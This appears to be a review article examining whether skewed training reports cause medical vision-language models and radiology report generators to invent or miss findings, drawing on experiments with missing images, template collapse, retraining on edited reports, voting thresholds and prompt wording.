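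Many of the mirages had nothing to do with medicine. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify a celestial object, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Inventing an image therefore doesn't depend on disease-heavy radiology reports, though training frequencies might still explain what a model invents.

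Asadi and colleagues examined the content of medical mirages by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a "final diagnosis". The prompt stated that one image was attached, although none was. They repeated the request 200 times, with different random seeds, for each of five image types: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a skin mole and a pathology slide.

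For all five image types, diseases together outnumbered the other answers. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe form of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. But "normal" was among the most common single answers, as was the category for responses without a diagnosis, which covered refusals, empty responses and mentions of the missing image.

These results are compatible because there are many diseases and only one "normal". Suppose 60 of 200 answers are "normal" and the other 140 are spread evenly over ten diseases. "Normal" is then more than four times as common as any one disease, yet 70% of the answers report disease. A user who asks once will probably get an answer that reports disease, while a program that collects many answers and keeps the most common one will get "normal".

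The experiment supports the premise for this model and this prompt. Asking for a final diagnosis may have encouraged the model to name a disease. Gemini's training data isn't public, so nobody can check whether the answers match how often each diagnosis appears there. Melanoma and severe heart attacks are probably far more common in textbooks and published cases than among ordinary moles and electrocardiograms, so the answers would be consistent with a model that learned from such material.

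Examples from the 200-question test show mirages in both directions:

| Model | Request | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Interpret a chest X-ray and say whether anything is abnormal | A full normal report with clear lungs and a normal heart |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Analyze an MRI scan for signs of acute infarction (a stroke) | A large stroke on the left side of the brain |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Examine a photograph of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease | Many small hemorrhages and yellowish deposits |

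GPT-5's request left open whether there was any disease, while the other two answers each named a disease. Asadi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate mirages, and each comes from a different model, so they show only that both kinds of answer occur.

### Answering as if an image were present

Models can also score well on image tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard benchmarks with the images or videos removed, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 44% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images and 61.5% with them. Guessing among five options would give 20%.

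They also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it outperformed all the larger models, which had the images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This supports the premise that models learn regularities from training text, but those regularities include clues in the wording of questions and answer options as well as disease frequencies.

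To find out whether the models were just guessing, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 two versions of the test. In what they call mirage mode, the model received the usual question with no image and no warning. In guess mode, the prompt added that the image was missing and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two.

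Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but that when it proceeds as if an image were present, it also draws on patterns in the benchmark that people can't easily spot. They did not examine the model's internal workings. A simpler explanation is that the extra instruction may have lowered the model's accuracy because it also asked for a reason, or because it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which told the model to use the image.

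Mirage mode is more relevant to report generators than explicit guessing, because nobody tells a model that a normal scan contains too little information. Tests in which the model is told to guess could therefore underestimate how much the language prior affects ordinary reports. But the comparison measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 names more diseases in one mode than in the other.

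### Full reports and single questions

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReportQA* that the direction of the bias depends on whether the model writes a report or answers questions. They turned 6,857 reports on chest X-rays and on CT scans of the brain, chest and abdomen into about 660,000 questions. They tested models in two ways, each with and without the images. In one, the model wrote a full report and a second language model answered the questions using only that report. In the other, the model answered the questions itself.

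Without images, the full reports had a strong bias towards "absent", and the second model counted most findings as negative. Answers to single questions had a milder bias towards "present".

Shi and colleagues think the training data are a likely cause. Complete radiology reports contain many negative and routine statements, so a model without visual evidence defaults to a generic normal report. A single question usually names a specific abnormality, which may prompt the model to confirm it. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

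The task closest to a report generator's work produced mostly negative findings, which is a problem for the argument. If corpora contain too much disease, that did not lead models to report disease by default in full reports. The text of the reports, which mostly describes normal anatomy, may matter more than the number of sick patients.

A bias towards "absent" doesn't guarantee a normal report, because even a few false findings among a hundred possible ones make it wrong. Some findings may also be counted as absent only because the report didn't mention them, since a report can't mention everything on such a long list.

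In HalluCXR, GPT-5.1 invented disease less often in yes-or-no answers than in longer outputs, which seemed to be the opposite pattern. But the longer outputs gave it more chances to fabricate a finding and included lists of possible diseases, which a standard report doesn't require.

One older model, GPT-4o-mini, scored better without images than with them in both tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that it relies more on text than on stable use of the image. Images seem to make such a model's answers worse, so its false findings on a normal scan could come from misreading the scan rather than from a habit of reporting disease. Shi and colleagues also saw signs that larger versions of another model, Qwen3.5, depended less on the text, but they call for tests on more models.

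### Collapse into a normal template

Some report generators write nearly the same normal report for many patients, even when the generators are given the scans. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*. They studied it in four models on chest CT scans from CT-RATE.

CT-CHAT, a model built for chest CT, gave 452 of 1,564 scans the same report, word for word. The report described open airways, a heart of normal size and no fluid around the heart. Another model, SAMF, repeated its most common report 325 times. The radiologists' most common report appeared 13 times.

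Exact copies don't capture reports that differ in wording but all describe a healthy chest. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues therefore also measured similarity in meaning. They used a neural network to turn each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that reports with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings of real reports on scans with none of 18 abnormalities, and compared each generated report with this average:

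normal bias similarity = cos(embedding of the generated report, average embedding of normal reports)

The cosine measures the angle between the two embeddings and is 1 if they point in the same direction. A high average over all scans means that the model tends to write normal reports, whatever the patients have. The table also shows how often the models reported findings that were present, for the rarest and most common quarters of the 18 abnormalities. The researchers designed CLarGen, their own system, to avoid collapse.

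| Model | Share of scans given its most common report | Normal bias similarity | Rare findings reported | Common findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 28.9% | 0.877 | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| SAMF | 20.8% | 0.918 | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| Reg2RG | 0.3% | 0.923 | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| HULU-Med | 0.7% | 0.845 | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| CLarGen | 1.8% | 0.730 | 62.8% | 62.2% |

Reg2RG hardly ever repeated a report exactly, but its reports were the most similar to normal ones. It never mentioned fluid around the heart, although 112 of the scans showed it. The similarity scores are easier to compare with each other than to interpret alone, because Maye-Lasserre and colleagues give no score for the radiologists' reports, and even a correct report on a sick patient contains a lot of normal text.

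They suggest that the models ignore weak visual evidence because training rewards the most frequent text. One experiment supports the idea that the evidence was available but unused. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of three image encoders, and its F1 rose from 0.385 with the weakest encoder to 0.512 with the strongest. The F1 of report generators built on the same encoders stayed between 0.184 and 0.193.

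This is the weak guidance that the third premise describes, but it led to missed disease instead of invented disease. Most CT-RATE scans are abnormal, yet the default report was normal, probably because the wording for disease varies, which makes a normal report the most predictable one.

CLarGen avoids collapse by separating detection from writing. A detector first lists the abnormalities, a search finds real reports with similar findings, and a language model uses both to write the report. This recovers many of the missed findings but adds false ones. CLarGen reported an average of 5.25 findings per scan, while the scans had only 3.43. Based on the share of real findings it caught, about 2.25 of the 5.25 were correct and 3.0 were false. A report generator that worked directly from the same encoder's output reported only 1.51 findings per scan, of which about 0.7 were false.

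### A fixed normal report as a baseline

Corbière and colleagues tested whether report generators make fewer errors than a fixed report that doesn't depend on the scan. For each collection, they built one normal report from the training data and used it for every patient. For MIMIC-CXR, they started from the most common findings section among the normal training reports. They counted clinically significant errors, both missed findings and unsupported ones, and compared the fixed report with 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models.

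The table shows the average number of significant errors per report. The last two columns split the best model's errors into findings it missed or got wrong and findings it added without support.

| Collection | Fixed normal report | Best model | Missed or wrong | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | NV-Reason-CT, 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | CT-CHAT, 2.63 | 2.26 | 0.37 |
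| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | nnFoundationViT, 5.38 | 4.07 | 1.31 |
| AMOS-MM (abdominal and pelvic CT) | 2.41 | NV-Reason-CT, 2.79 | 2.24 | 0.55 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.53 | CheXagent-2, 2.08 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| IU X-Ray (chest X-ray) | 0.38 | MAIRA-2, 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Corbière and colleagues compared CT models with the fixed report 41 times, once for each combination of model and collection. The model did significantly worse in 38 of these comparisons. Only NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT beat the fixed report, both on CT-RATE. Chest X-ray models did better, beating it in six of 30 comparisons, including three on MIMIC-CXR.

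The fixed report is clinically useless because it misses nearly all significant disease, but it does well in this comparison because it almost never includes disease that isn't there. The CT models found some of the disease it missed, but most added even more unsupported findings, between 0.4 and 3.2 per report. If an unsupported finding counted half as much as a missed one, models would beat the fixed report in seven of the 41 comparisons instead of two.

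Some unsupported findings may have been real abnormalities that the radiologist left out. But on AMOS-MM, 69% of the best model's unsupported findings would have to be discounted for the model to tie with the fixed report. The figure is 43% on CTRG-Chest but only 3% on Merlin-CT, so the two are practically tied there.

CT-CHAT is the clearest example of a model reporting disease that doesn't come from the image. The table compares its reports on CT-RATE with how common each finding is, using counts that Bumgardner and colleagues published for 2,984 scans from the same collection.

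| Finding | Scans that have it | CT-CHAT reports it when the radiologist did | CT-CHAT reports it when the radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 23% | 57% | 49% |
| Emphysema (damaged, overinflated lung tissue) | 20% | 65% | 58% |
| Lung nodule | 45% | 64% | 60% |

CT-CHAT's statements about these findings hardly depended on the scan, whereas NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of the scans with it and 11% of those without it. CT-CHAT's results support the premise that models default to what they usually write when the image has little influence on the text, which in this case was to report disease.

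But CT-CHAT reported atelectasis about twice as often as it occurs, and emphysema about three times as often, so it did not simply reproduce the frequencies of the collection. One possible reason is that its developers also trained it on millions of questions and answers, and those questions may have mentioned disease more often than the reports did.

Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, generated text saying that the patient had had a hysterectomy for 84% of all Merlin-CT scans. The rate was 86% for patients whose reports describe a prostate. Hysterectomies can't be that common in a collection that includes many men, so the model didn't accurately reproduce how often they occur among the patients. Decoding may have turned a common phrase into a nearly constant one.

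In one study, CT-CHAT appears to repeat a normal report, while in another it appears to report disease by default. These results are compatible if the model gives a stock normal report for some scans and reports the same few common findings for many others. The two groups may also have used different prompts or settings.

### An early example on mostly normal X-rays

Researchers had noticed the bias towards normal reports before the current models existed. Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023), in *Replace and Report*, had a radiologist review 500 reports generated by each of two models on IU X-Ray, where most studies are normal. CDGPT2, a 2021 model they used for comparison, was accurate on 99% of the normal reports but only 36.5% of the abnormal ones. Of the abnormal reports, 47.1% lacked important details and 16.4% were misleading.

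Kale and colleagues blamed the training text, because even abnormal reports consist mostly of normal sentences. Their own system started from a fixed normal report and replaced sentences only where it detected disease. It was accurate on 63% of abnormal reports and nearly all normal ones. The review counted 201 normal cases for CDGPT2 and 183 for their system, so the two systems' percentages may not cover the same scans.

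CDGPT2's errors fit the idea that models learn how often findings appear in their training reports. It was trained on mostly normal cases and wrote misleading reports for about 1% of normal cases, while R2Gen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, which has sicker patients, and often invented disease on normal scans. The models and the scoring also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training reports.

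### What pushes a model to one side

The type of request seems to strongly affect what a model writes. A model asked for a full report can write the conventional normal version from memory, but a request for a diagnosis has no conventional normal answer. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro mostly named diseases in *Mirage*, while the models in ReportQA mostly left diseases out of their full reports.

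How often phrases appear in the training reports also affects which errors a model makes. Most stock phrases describe healthy anatomy, but an abnormality with its own stock phrase can become part of the default report, as may have happened with Merlin's hysterectomies. The same model can therefore miss rare diseases and invent common ones.

Developers can also change how many findings a model reports without changing the patients in the training data. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained CLarGen's detector with a penalty that gave rare abnormalities more weight, to stop the model from ignoring them. The detector reported 6.06 findings per scan, compared with 3.43 in the reference labels. The report generators used the same image encoder and were trained on the same collection, which over-represented disease, but with the ordinary next-word penalty they reported only 1.51 and 1.97.

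## What happens when the training reports are changed

To find out whether training on disease-heavy reports makes a model invent disease, researchers have to change the reports, retrain the same model and see what it writes about normal scans.

### The missing experiment

A controlled version of this experiment would train several copies of one report generator on the same number of studies but vary the share that are normal, for example 10%, 50% and 90%. Each copy would write reports on new scans that several radiologists had confirmed as normal. If the argument is right, the copy trained on the fewest normal studies should invent the most disease. The test would also need diseased scans, to identify any copy that never reports disease.

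No published study appears to have varied the share of normal studies in the training data and then counted false findings in reports on normal scans. Sun and colleagues counted false findings in reports on 30 normal chest X-rays, but they compared different methods, not different shares of normal studies in training.

*Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) comes closest to varying that share, although its model, like BiomedCLIP, scores how well an image matches a text and doesn't write reports. The researchers added 130,000 normal chest X-rays from a private collection to MIMIC-CXR, so that normal scans made up more than half of the training set. They then tested whether the model, given a normal scan, could find the one normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones. Its accuracy rose from 0.7% on one measurement and 3.1% on another without the added scans to above 80% on both with them.

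The effect is very large, but it doesn't show that the model became better at telling normal scans from diseased ones. A model that matched every scan to the normal report would score 100% on this test. The added scans also enlarged the training set, came from a different source and all carried the same label, "No active lung lesion". The model's accuracy fell on tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

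*DiffVP* (2026) describes a CT report generator that compares scans with a pool of normal ones. When the researchers mixed abnormal scans into the pool, the F1 score for abnormalities fell from 0.421 to 0.166 with 10% abnormal scans, and to 0.128 with 50%. This design clearly needs a pool free of abnormal scans. But the experiment changed the reference scans and left the training reports as they were, and F1 doesn't distinguish invented disease from missed disease.

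### Training without the normal text

Bumgardner and colleagues made the most drastic change to the reports themselves. They first trained their chest CT model, Ker-VLJEPA, on the full reports in CT-RATE, which describe mostly normal anatomy. Within one to four passes through the data, the model began to write generic normal reports regardless of the scan, a form of template collapse. In the best of these runs, its F1 for 18 abnormalities peaked at 0.304 and then fell to around 0.15.

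Their explanation is that a language model can predict sentences about healthy anatomy from the text alone, so training on those sentences reinforces its habitual wording and does little to teach it to use the image. Descriptions of disease are harder to predict without the scan.

The researchers replaced each training report with short descriptions of only the abnormalities present, in random order. Scans without any of the 18 abnormalities kept a one-line report: "No significant thoracic abnormalities identified." F1 rose to 0.427, and the model no longer collapsed.

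Like template collapse in other models, the failure on full reports is evidence against the argument about disease-heavy corpora, but the results after the training reports were changed fit the argument better. The table compares Ker-VLJEPA with U-VLM, the previous best model on this benchmark.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-VLM | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.414 |
| Ker-VLJEPA, trained on abnormal text | 0.517 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
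| Ker-VLJEPA, then retrained on full reports | 0.524 | 0.389 | 0.429 |

Ker-VLJEPA finds more disease than U-VLM, and more of what it reports is false. From the published results for each abnormality, we calculate that the final version reports about 4.6 findings per scan, of which roughly 1.8 are correct and 2.8 are false. The scans have about 3.5 findings each.

Removing the normal text may have caused this over-reporting, but so may the differences between the two models' image encoders and training. The first phase of Ker-VLJEPA's training gave examples of a rare abnormality up to ten times the usual weight, which tends to make a model report rare findings too often. The final model does this with medical material, such as tubes and implants, which it reports on about 1,140 of the 2,984 test scans although only 306 have any.

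It would be fairer to compare Ker-VLJEPA before and after the change in training reports. But Bumgardner and colleagues give only the F1 of the earlier runs, and F1 can rise because a model misses less disease, even if it invents more. Some of the gain may also come from the new reports describing the same 18 abnormalities that the scoring program looks for.

About 35–40% of the training reports still described a patient without any listed abnormality, the same share as before the change. But the reports on sick patients no longer contained statements such as "no pleural effusion". A model trained this way has only two kinds of report to imitate, a single reassuring sentence or a list of diseases. It has never seen a report that lists diseases and also rules something out.

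If the missing normal text caused the false findings, putting it back should reduce them. Bumgardner and colleagues put it back in a last phase of training, and precision rose only from 0.380 to 0.389. This is a weak test because they designed that phase to change the model as little as possible. They froze the connections between the image and the language model and cut the learning rate to a fortieth of its previous value. In four earlier attempts that did not freeze those connections, F1 never exceeded 0.304, which suggests that training on the full reports again led the model to ignore the scans.

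Reusing the connecting layers from an earlier run raised precision from 0.391 to 0.437, even though the training reports stayed the same. This effect was larger than that of restoring all the normal sentences.

Bumgardner and colleagues also tested what the model trained on abnormal text would write without an image. On 304 scans, replacing the visual tokens with zeros cut precision from 0.408 to 0.114. They conclude that the model reports findings indiscriminately without the scan, which would support the premise that it relies on learned frequencies when the image gives no guidance.

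Low precision alone doesn't show that the model writes more disease without the right scan. In the test collection, each of the 18 abnormalities affects an average of 19% of scans, so a model that named findings at random would have a precision of about 0.19, however many it named. The model's precision was close to that, at 0.204, when it received another patient's visual tokens. This shows that correct findings depend on the right scan. In another part of the paper, Bumgardner and colleagues suggest that zeros make the model cautious, which would mean fewer findings. Counting the findings in each condition would show whether the model writes more or fewer.

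### Adding the normal observations that radiologists omit

Other researchers have instead added normal text. *TotalFM* (2026) paired organs on CT scans with the sentences that describe them, and about 60% of the pairs reported disease. The researchers assumed that any organ a report didn't mention was normal, and they wrote about 110,000 stock sentences describing those organs as normal. They did this to help a model match images with text.

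Gulluk and Gevaert tested a more careful version on report generators. Their method, SemEnrich, uses report sentences that they grouped by meaning. For each report, it looks for groups of normal findings that often occur with all the groups already in the report and with each other, then adds one sentence from each until no more fit. Two groups must occur together in at least three reports to qualify.

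In one of Gulluk and Gevaert's examples, the original report describes a suspected mass near the root of the right lung. The program added that the lung volumes were normal and the bones of the chest intact. They also checked whether the program had mistaken abnormal sentences for normal ones, and estimate that this happened in 0.22% of the additions to MIMIC-CXR.

They built report generators on five language models and trained two versions of each on ReXGradient-160K, one with the original reports and one with the enriched reports. The scans and the rest of the training were the same, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one between Ker-VLJEPA and U-VLM. For a third version, the program added as many sentences to the reports as for the second, but chose them at random. The table shows F1 on the 14 CheXpert entries, averaged over five training runs.

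| Language model | Original reports | Normal sentences added | Random sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.364 | 0.365 | 0.300 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.271 | 0.297 | 0.231 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.413 | 0.397 | 0.289 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.336 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.252 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.369 | 0.282 |

The added normal sentences raised the average by only 0.009, less than the typical variation between training runs, and the Llama-based model got worse. The gain was larger on 20,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, from 0.527 to 0.558. Scores for wording improved more. On MIMIC-CXR, one score for overlap with the radiologist's words rose from 0.239 to 0.304, as we might expect from a model that has learned to write more of the usual normal sentences.

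Gulluk and Gevaert report neither specificity nor the rate of fabrications on normal scans, so their results don't show whether the extra normal text made the models less likely to invent disease. But if a shortage of normal statements were a major cause of fabrications, we might have expected F1 to improve by more than 0.009.

Adding random sentences was an accidental test of the opposite change. The program chose the sentences without regard to whether they were normal or abnormal. Most of the sentence groups in MIMIC-CXR are abnormal, and if the same is true of ReXGradient-160K, most of the added sentences described diseases that the patients didn't have. F1 fell for all five models, by 0.078 on average. This shows that false statements of disease in training reports do harm. It doesn't show what accurate reports on too many sick patients would do, because the random sentences were unrelated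 to the images and so also trained the models to rely less on the images.

### Precision and how common a finding is

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of how often findings appear in training reports, without changing the reports. They trained a report generator called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR. Its precision was higher for findings that appeared more often in the training reports, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For R2Gen, another report generator, the correlation was 0.78. They suggest that a better balance of findings in the training data could reduce invented disease.

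Precision, however, depends on how common a finding is among the test patients, even if a model reads every finding equally well. Suppose a model detects half of all real cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other scans. In 1,000 scans, a finding present in 40% of them yields 200 correct reports and 60 false ones, a precision of 77%. A finding present in 2% yields 10 correct reports and 98 false ones, a precision of 9%. Findings that are common in the training reports are usually common in the test set too, so the correlation would appear whatever the model had learned.

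As a baseline, Quigley and colleagues gave each test scan a randomly chosen training report, which can't depend on the scan, and found the same upward trend. The correlation for the random reports, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.83.

We also used the random reports to estimate how often RadTex raised false alarms. The random reports' precision for a finding is roughly the share of test scans that have it. We combined that share with RadTex's precision and recall to get the estimates in the last column.

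| Finding | Precision of random reports | Precision of RadTex | RadTex's false alarms, as a share of scans without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 34.6% | 54.3% | 26% |
| Enlarged heart | 27.6% | 36.9% | 33% |
| Edema | 26.5% | 46.8% | 17% |
| Pneumothorax | 2.2% | 15.4% | 3% |
| Fracture | 1.9% | 8.5% | 1% |

RadTex is usually wrong when it mentions a fracture, but it rarely mentions one, and it invents an effusion or an enlarged heart far more often. The false-alarm rates therefore suggest the opposite of what the precision figures seem to show, and they better fit the premise that models learn how often each finding occurs. As in HalluCXR, common findings may also be easier to confuse with healthy anatomy. Only retraining on a different mix of reports could separate the two explanations.

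Quigley and colleagues put pneumothorax at 23.6% of training reports, but Johnson and colleagues' labels for the same collection are positive in only 4.1%. The higher figure probably includes reports that rule out a pneumothorax.

RadTex also did poorly on normal scans. Only 33.8% of test images labeled "No Finding" received a report with the same label, so about two thirds got a report with at least one possible abnormality. Some of those labels will be wrong. In one example, the radiologist's entire report was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", but RadTex described a mildly enlarged heart and old rib fractures.

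### Removing references to earlier scans

The clearest evidence that training text can cause fabrications involves comparisons with earlier scans. MAIRA-2 wrote these comparisons even when it had no earlier scan.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, removed comparisons with earlier exams from the MIMIC-CXR reports. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the reports and, as a separate method, a smaller model to mark the words to delete. They then retrained an existing system, CXR-RePaiR, on the edited reports, and its output became more similar to the radiologists' reports. CXR-RePaiR retrieves text from real reports, so it can only produce phrases that appear in them.

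Quigley and colleagues ran a more informative version of the experiment with RadTex, which writes its own sentences. At first, 43.0% of its reports referred to an earlier scan. The researchers then deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" (as in "compared" and "comparison") and trained the model again. References to earlier scans fell by 99.8%. The F1 for disease fell by 4.0%, perhaps because the deleted sentences also contained real findings.

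The researchers changed one feature of the training text, retrained the model and found that the corresponding fabrication almost disappeared. Supporting the argument about disease requires the same kind of experiment. The effect may have been narrower than the figure suggests, because the same program selected the sentences for deletion and later counted the references. Sample reports from RadTex still describe edema that "has worsened" and devices that are "unchanged in position". Both phrases imply an earlier scan, and neither contains the deleted words.

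Disease differs from these comparisons in two ways. An effusion is often visible on the X-ray, but nothing in a single X-ray shows whether an earlier one exists, so the model can only follow patterns in the training reports when it writes a comparison. Researchers can also delete all comparisons from those reports without losing anything the model should write, but they have to keep some mentions of effusion because the model must report real ones. They can only change how often effusions appear, and a change in proportion may have a much smaller effect than complete removal.

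### When the mix makes little difference

An experiment outside medicine did vary the ratio of ordinary to misleading questions while keeping the size of the training set fixed. In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. A misleading question might be "Where is the ship?" for an image without ships. An even split gave the highest share of answers free of hallucinations, but the differences between ratios were minimal.

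Training on 15,000 questions of each kind raised the share of answers without hallucinations from 70.4% to 77.3%. So examples in which the right answer is that something is absent may be useful even if their exact proportion matters little.

A misleading question only loosely resembles a request to describe the disease on a normal scan. Zhou and colleagues varied the questions, not how often ships appear in the images. Qwen2-VL had also learned from a vast amount of other data before this training, so adding or removing a few thousand questions of one kind may not be enough to undo its habits. An overall score can also hide changes if training on more misleading questions prevents some invented objects but causes the model to deny as many real ones.

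In medical imaging, *MedHallTune* (2025) compared training on examples with hallucinations, examples without them, and both together, and found that the two kinds complement each other. This experiment also varied the type of example, not the share of healthy patients.

### Correcting the output after training

Developers can also leave the training reports unchanged and make it harder for a finding to enter the final report. Wang and Li tried this with the six models in HalluCXR. For each scan, they counted how many models reported each of the twelve abnormalities and kept a finding only if its count reached a threshold.

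They also tried two weighted votes. The first gave more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy. The second weighted each model by its past performance on the finding in question. The table shows the results for all 856 scans, normal and diseased together.

| Rule | Absent findings reported (fabrication) | Present findings missed (omission) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 32.9% | 12.4% |
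| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| At least five | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| All six | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| Weighted by confidence match | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

Requiring three votes instead of one cuts fabrication by 84%, but this exaggerates the benefit because the one-vote rule accepts any finding from any model, and so includes the mistakes of all six. We calculate from the table that the average single model reports 9.0% of absent findings and misses 55.7% of present ones. Compared with that average, requiring three votes lowers fabrication by about 40% and omission slightly.

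If the 5.4% also held for normal scans and the errors were independent, about half of those scans would still receive at least one false finding.

Researchers can compare the rise in omissions with the fall in fabrications to help distinguish a shifted threshold for reporting disease from poor discrimination, in which the model has trouble telling diseased scans from healthy ones.

If every real finding received at least four votes and no false finding received more than two, requiring three votes would remove all the false findings without losing any real disease. The threshold would then have been the whole problem. If the votes were unrelated to the scans, a stricter rule would remove equal shares of the true and false findings of any given kind.

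The actual votes fall between these cases. Requiring three votes instead of one removes 84% of the false findings and 46% of the true ones. The models extract information from the scans, and a low threshold accounts for many of the fabrications under the loosest rule. But every rule in the table leaves at least one of the two error rates at 30% or more, so no threshold would make this group of models accurate.

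Part of the apparent skill comes from favoring common diseases. A program that ignored the scans could report the five most common findings in the sample (effusion, opacity, enlarged heart, atelectasis and edema) for everyone. By the sample's label counts, it would report 35.4% of absent findings and miss 17.8% of present ones. The rule that accepts a single vote does only slightly better, at 32.9% and 12.4%. The three-vote rule is much better than guessing by frequency. A program that reported only an effusion on every scan would fabricate slightly more findings than the three-vote rule and miss 80% of present findings instead of 53%.

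The models also tend to report the same false findings. If six models each reported 9% of absent findings independently, three or more would report the same one about 1.2% of the time. The actual rate was 5.4%. The models could share a tendency to name common diseases, which would fit the argument about training reports. But a misleading shadow could also lead several models to the same error, and some of the shared findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out.

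Weighting the votes by confidence gives Gemini 3 Flash 39.5% of the total weight because its stated confidence best matches its overall accuracy, yet it made errors on 89.1% of its outputs for normal scans. A weight that suits a ward full of sick patients can therefore be too large for a screening programme, where most scans are normal.

Correcting a prior for a healthier population removes true findings along with false ones, as a stricter vote does. To reduce both missed and false findings at once, the models would have to get more information from the scan.

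## Other causes of the same error

Rewording the prompt or adding a patient's history doesn't change a model's training reports. If the model then invents more disease on the same normal scan, something other than skew in those reports caused the increase. Researchers can test most of the rival explanations by changing one factor and keeping the training reports the same.

### The wording of the request

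The prompt "Describe the findings" suggests that there is something to find, as does a request for a differential diagnosis. People usually write such requests about abnormal images, so a model that produces a plausible continuation will name something abnormal. Comparing HalluCXR's prompts can't isolate this effect because they also differ in the kind of answer required.

In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared two wordings of the same question. They asked MedGemma-27B whether 492 MIMIC-CXR scans without a positive finding showed any acute problem in the heart or lungs. Specificity was 6% with the wording "Does this chest X-ray show…" and 29% with "Is … present on this chest X-ray?", so the second wording produced about 113 fewer false alarms on the same scans.

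The result shows that a trivial edit to a question can change how often a model reports disease. It doesn't show how much a leading question adds, because neither wording is more leading than the other. Even with the better wording, the model was wrong on 71% of these scans. The researchers inferred the model's answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word, which only approximates what it would have written.

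Some models are much less sensitive to wording. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a report and four equivalent prompts asking whether a chest X-ray was abnormal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between answers to the four prompts was 0.753 for GPT-5 and 0.046 for Janus-Pro, a small open model.

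A change in accuracy may also come from refusals. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), the model Gemma scored 56% on one wording of a question about pneumonia and 15% on another. But its refusal rate was 1% with the first wording and 84% with the second, so most of the drop came from refusals rather than invented disease.

Rewording the prompt doesn't correct every habitual error. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on images of typical and unusual anatomy, and they did worse on the unusual ones. Nine variations of the prompt failed to close the gap for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4 Maverick.

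An image can also contain a leading suggestion. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a case in which the model answered "Yes" when asked about an abnormality in an image that had a marker drawn on it but no abnormality.

### Clinical history and other context

Radiologists read scans with the patient's history in mind. Bayes' rule supports this, because a cough and fever make pneumonia more likely. But a model can invent findings when it uses the history in place of the image.

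In *Revolution or risk?* (2024), Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues showed GPT-4V 206 images chosen for their unequivocal findings. When the model was given only the image, its first diagnosis was correct for 8.3%. With the patient's age, sex and complaint, accuracy rose to 29.1%, and the number of fabricated findings fell from 142 to 116. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a later comparison of seven models on 180 images, context also raised accuracy, from 10.6% to 24.0%, and lowered the share of responses with a fabricated finding from 81.4% to 67.4%.

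Context therefore reduced fabrication on these images. A likely reason is that the history suggested the right disease, and a model that predicts the right disease will often describe findings that happen to be present.

A normal image removes that advantage. Huppertz and colleagues took the histories from 47 cases that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly only after receiving the history, and paired each one with a normal image of the same kind. GPT-4V recognized the image as normal in just 4 of the 47 pairings. The researchers had selected cases in which the history had already changed the answer, so the error rate on ordinary normal scans could be lower. They don't say how often GPT-4V would have invented disease on these normal images without the history.

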